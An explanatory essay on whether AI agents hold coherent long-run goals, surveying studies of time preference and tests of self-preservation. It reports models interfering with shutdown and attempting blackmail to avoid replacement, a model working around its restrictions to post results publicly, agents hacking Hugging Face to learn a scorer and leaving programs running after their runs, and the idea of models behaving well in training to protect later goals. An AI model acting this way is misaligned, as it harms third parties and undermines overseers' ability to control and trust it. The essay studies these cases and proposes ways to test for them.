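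Removing cycles from an agent's preferences gives it a consistent ranking, but that ranking can favour anything. A robot that only twitches is coherent if it ranks twitching highest. An agent could assign a utility of 1 to every action that follows the laboratory's procedures and 0 to every other action, and no series of trades would exploit it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh noted that it is easy to find a sum that makes any given policy optimal. So we can't infer from coherence alone whether an agent will resist shutdown. A chess program that considers only legal moves can beat any human player without ever searching for a way to keep its computer running after the game.

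This means coherence arguments don't prove that trained systems have such goals, but it leaves a weaker prediction, that training tends to produce agents that care about results. Results are often easier to score than conduct. A laboratory can count the facts an agent has found by Friday, while checking whether it found them properly takes an expert. But developers also want agents that follow instructions, since few customers would give a disobedient agent access to their systems. And an agent can care about results without caring about the distant future, for example if it only wants to find as many facts as possible by Friday.

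### How coherent current models are

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, from a list of 500. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A single utility score for each outcome predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their prizes.

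The researchers also wrote 20 scenarios in which two starting situations led to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. Larger models more consistently valued the starting situations by the endings they were likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose their highest-rated option just over 60% of the time.

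This is good evidence that larger models rank outcomes more coherently, at least when asked, but it doesn't show that they add up utility over time. An agent that judges each outcome only by its effects that day could rank outcomes as coherently as one that looks centuries ahead.

A plain sum also requires additivity, which makes an agent indifferent between a reliable income and an all-or-nothing gamble with the same average. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens, while GPT-5.6 valued it at about 9.5, which the researchers count as fully risk neutral in their test. Rewording the question hardly changed the answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 was generally more cautious, and its valuation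 moved by up to 1.5 tokens depending on how the researchers presented the options.

Several recent models come close to additivity when the prizes are tokens and nothing happens later. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that choices between lotteries may not predict how a model behaves as an agent.

### Goals that outlast the training episode

In a 2023 report, Carlsmith asked whether AI systems might behave well during training in order to gain power afterwards. This would usually require a goal that reaches beyond the *episode*, his term for the period over which training actively pushes the model to perform well. Suppose the laboratory trains the fact-discovering agent on separate seven-day runs and scores each run only on the facts discovered in it. The agent might learn to want as many facts as possible by the end of the week, or to want them indefinitely.

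Both goals lead to the same actions on most days, but they can differ when the agent can invest. With seven days left, an agent with either goal will spend a day rebuilding the instrument to find six facts a day instead of five. With three days left, an agent with the weekly goal will keep the old instrument and find 15 facts. An agent that wants facts for ever, has γ = 0.99 and expects to keep running will rebuild the instrument and find only 12 by the end of the week. Training therefore works against the longer goal if runs often include late opportunities to invest. Otherwise, training has little effect on which of the two goals the agent ends up with.

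Carlsmith describes two ways the longer goal could arise. A model might learn to want facts, with no time limit on that goal, before it understands that it is in training. Or training might lead to a long-term goal later, because a model that has one and understands its situation has a reason to score well. If it scores badly, the laboratory may change its goal. A far-sighted agent would lose much more from that than from postponing the rebuild, so it keeps the old instrument and finds its 15 facts. Its good score would then not show which goal it had.

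There are also reasons to expect shorter-term goals. A model that wants to do well in the current episode doesn't need the extra reasoning to work out that good scores protect a later goal. Developers can also add training runs in which pursuing the longer-term goal lowers the score, though this works best before the model can recognise what they are doing. Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25% that sufficiently advanced, goal-directed models trained with standard methods would behave well in training to protect a later goal. This was his own judgement, not based on direct measurements.

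Longer training episodes would matter even if an agent's goals never extended past the end of the episode. An agent that learned to care about what happens during a month-long episode would have a reason to avoid shutdown for most of that month, just as the agent with a thirty-day assignment would.

### Choosing between money now and money later

Mazeika and colleagues also measured time preference directly. They gave models a choice between $1,000 immediately and another sum, from $500 to $30,000, after one to sixty months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as highly as the immediate $1,000. They used these estimates to plot how quickly the value a model placed on money fell as the delay grew.

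GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, while the exponential curve that a fixed γ would produce fitted them poorly. Among larger models, hyperbolic curves generally fitted better and exponential ones worse. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that these models give considerable weight to the future, because hyperbolic curves fall slowly at long delays. But the hyperbolic fit also counts against a discounted sum with a fixed γ. If a model applied the same hyperbolic curve afresh each day, it would abandon its plans, like the agent that planned to take eight facts and then took five. The main analysis left out models whose answers didn't give a consistent curve.

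Choices about money are an imperfect measure of how much anyone values the future. A person who invests $1,000 at 5% a year will have about $1,276 in five years, so even a very patient person should take $1,000 now over a smaller sum at that date. A model never receives the money, and it might have learned this rule from finance textbooks without having any time preference of its own.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a 27-question test that psychologists use with people. The test estimates a discount rate k, where a sum A paid after D days has a present value of A/(1+kD). The last column below shows the result of applying this formula to $100.

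| Respondents | k | Present value of $100 in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| People dependent on heroin | 0.025 | $29 |
| Human comparison group | 0.013 | $43 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $80 |
| Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | $86 |

By this measure, the models are much more patient than people. But when the researchers searched for the sum at which Qwen3-4B would switch from the immediate reward to the later one, they got a median k of 0.018 and a maximum of 0.657. The median indicates less patience than the human comparison group showed. With Qwen3-8B, they found a switching point for only 8 of the 27 questions, even though they raised the later reward to as much as twenty times the immediate one.

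Asking the models to explain their reasoning didn't make them consistent. Qwen3-4B turned down $620 in a week for $31 today and mentioned possible inflation. When the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer as a heroin user, it chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had at once, saying that waiting might help with impulse control. These answers don't fit any stable discount rate. Most models in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also didn't follow the expected pattern when choosing between smaller immediate sums and larger later ones.

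Newer models do better when there is a correct answer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. In some versions the money had to arrive within one to five years, so only the smaller sum would come in time. A small Qwen model still chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. The Claude models, GPT-5.4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in at least 95% of cases. This shows that these models can reason about a given deadline, but it doesn't show how far ahead they would look without one.

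Instructions can change a model's apparent patience. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when given future-oriented prompts. Models in the donation game also changed how much they cooperated when researchers gave them a different discount factor.

### Waiting for a second marshmallow

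Repeated decisions can reveal more about an AI system's goals than a single answer. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, which offers children one treat now or two later. In each simulated minute, an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could either wait or eat the marshmallow, which earned it 1 point and ended its game. Agents that waited about twenty minutes earned 2 points. About 76% of the 19,200 agents waited to the end.

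An agent with a fixed γ should wait if γ is above about 0.965 per minute. Its reason to wait then grows every minute as the larger reward gets closer, so it should either eat at once or wait until the end. About 12.5% of the agents ate at the start, but 11.6% waited for a while and then gave in. Those that gave in may have been choosing partly at random, but they were not following a plan based on a fixed γ.

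The agents' assigned characters made a large difference. In any given minute, the odds of eating were about 66 times higher for an agent told it was a child than for one told it was an adult. When the researchers removed both the ages and the descriptions of how much the agents liked sweets, nearly all the agents waited. Imitation explains the effect of the characters well. It might also explain the waiting, since the model's training data probably includes many accounts of the original experiment in which waiting was the admirable choice.

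### Tests of self-preservation and power-seeking

In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown despite instructions to allow it, in as many as 97% of runs under certain conditions. The rate depended on how strongly the researchers emphasised the instruction, where they placed it, and whether the wording suggested self-preservation.

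Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model stopped resisting shutdown when they made it clear that allowing it took priority over finishing the problems. The assigned task therefore explains much of the resistance. The model had to stay on to finish even a short task, and without clear priorities it put the task first. A model that cared about its own long-term future would have little reason to accept shutdown just because the instructions were clearer, unless it was hiding its aims.

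In 2025, Anthropic tested models for agentic misalignment by putting them in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. The scenario combined a threat to the model with a conflict over its assigned goal, and left few other ways to prevent the replacement. In a related test, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was being tested.

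These results show that models can take drastic action to avoid replacement, but not how far ahead the models were looking. The story also resembled a thriller, so the models may have been partly imitating fiction. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both experiments.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models prefer outcomes that give an AI more power. They labelled each outcome by how much power it would give and compared the labels with the models' utilities. Models of all sizes moderately favoured non-coercive power. Aversion to coercive power increased with model size, although a few capable models still favoured it. Instrumental convergence could explain the preference for non-coercive power, but so could imitation of people, who generally like influence and money.

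### Long-running agents that broke the rules

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that a model trained for long-running work broke rules during internal use. It describes a test in which the model had to improve the training of a small language model. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that step.

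The assigned task is enough to explain this case. The model had conflicting instructions and persisted with one of them, which didn't require it to value anything after the submission. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs. When it trained the model to remember them better, the model kept to its limits for longer. If a model forgets some of its instructions, the goal it acts on may change partway through the run. A fixed utility function would then describe the whole run badly, however persistent the model is.

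A much larger incident that month involved tens of thousands of OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

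They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. These agents had found a way to produce the correct final answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got them. *Deviant Machines* (2026) compares this account with those of Hugging Face, which suspected that the agents were looking for reference solutions, and OpenAI, which emphasised their mistaken belief about the scorer.

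A wish to score well explains most of this. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that discussed altering the record of their work wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. The agents' activity against Hugging Face also fell when it produced little of use for cheating, though many of their runs had ended by then. Agents that wanted lasting control of computers would have had reason to keep their access even if it revealed nothing about the scorer. More than 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack soon joined in, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

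But some agents did things that couldn't improve their own scores. They ran experiments that risked ruining their own task in order to give the others information. Some also left behind programs that reported on the scorer after their own runs had ended. Part of the explanation is that many had little to lose, and recruiters among the agents looked for those with little budget left. That doesn't explain why they wanted to help, which Wijk and colleagues attribute partly to a general inclination to help their peers. These agents did care about something beyond their own episode, but as far as the evidence shows, they cared only about the success of other agents in the same evaluation over the next few days.

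The results of attempts to reproduce the incident also fit explanations based on the task and training. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), agents that couldn't finish their task asked for help on a channel that nobody had assigned to them. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), nearly all the agents tried to cheat, and they contacted other agents much more often when told that they had been trained to collaborate. The paper calls this crude evidence that training agents to work together could increase unwanted coordination.

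### Why long tasks don't reveal long-run values

In May 2026 METR estimated the task horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, meaning it could complete about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person that long. METR gave only a lower bound because it considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

We can't infer the model's discount factor from this measurement, because such tests normally offer no reward for stopping early. Suppose a task takes 960 steps, and an agent with γ = 0.9 per step gets one unit of utility for completing it. At the start, the discounted value of finishing is about 10⁻⁴⁴, but stopping is worth nothing, so the agent carries on. If it could earn a thousandth of a unit by stopping at once, it would stop. The marshmallow game provides some evidence about patience because the agents could always take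 a smaller reward.

Finishing a long task does not show whether an agent values anything that happens after the task is done. Longer task horizons still matter indirectly. They let developers train agents on longer episodes, which could lead to longer-term goals, and they make agents that already have such goals better at achieving them.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers can tell these explanations apart only in situations where the explanations predict different behaviour. The table gives three possibilities for an agent that gathers facts during a run of fixed length.

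| What the researchers change | Long-run goal of finding facts | Assigned task only | High score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can build an instrument that will be useful only after the run | Builds it | Doesn't build it | Doesn't build it |
| The score becomes final before the task is finished | Keeps working if the facts still count | Keeps working | Stops |
| An equally good replacement will take over after shutdown | Accepts shutdown | Accepts shutdown if the replacement will finish the task | Resists if its own score would suffer |

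To test for imitation, researchers could repeat each experiment with the same payoffs but no mention of AI, shutdown or rebellion. If the agent's behaviour depends on the story, imitation is the better explanation. If it depends on the payoffs in every version, the agent probably has a goal that explains its choices. The third test also distinguishes an agent that wants facts to be discovered from one that values its own survival, because only the second would resist even a perfect replacement.

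If an agent seems to have a long-run goal, researchers could check whether it has a consistent discount factor, γ. By Saklakov's threshold, if an agent gives up a day's output when this is certain to remove a 1% daily risk of shutdown, but not when the risk is 0.01%, its γ is between about 0.909 and 0.990. It should then accept a one-day rebuild of its instrument but refuse one that takes nineteen days. If it chooses differently, a single discount factor doesn't explain both decisions.

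Researchers could also adjust the model's internal activity. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this with a small Qwen model and raised the relative odds that it would favour a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) describes a way to test whether a similar adjustment, derived from short-term and long-term answers, also changes the model's advice about sums of money. The next step would be to test whether it changes how much an agent will give up to keep running or to gain resources. If only the financial advice changes, answers about money are a poor guide to the agent's own aims.

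All these tests are less reliable if the agent realises what they are for. Agents in *OpenAI-HuggingFace* often considered that they might be in an evaluation, and far-sighted agents have the most reason to behave well during a test. Researchers can compare runs in which an agent mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, as Anthropic did in its blackmail experiment, but an agent might suspect a test without mentioning it.
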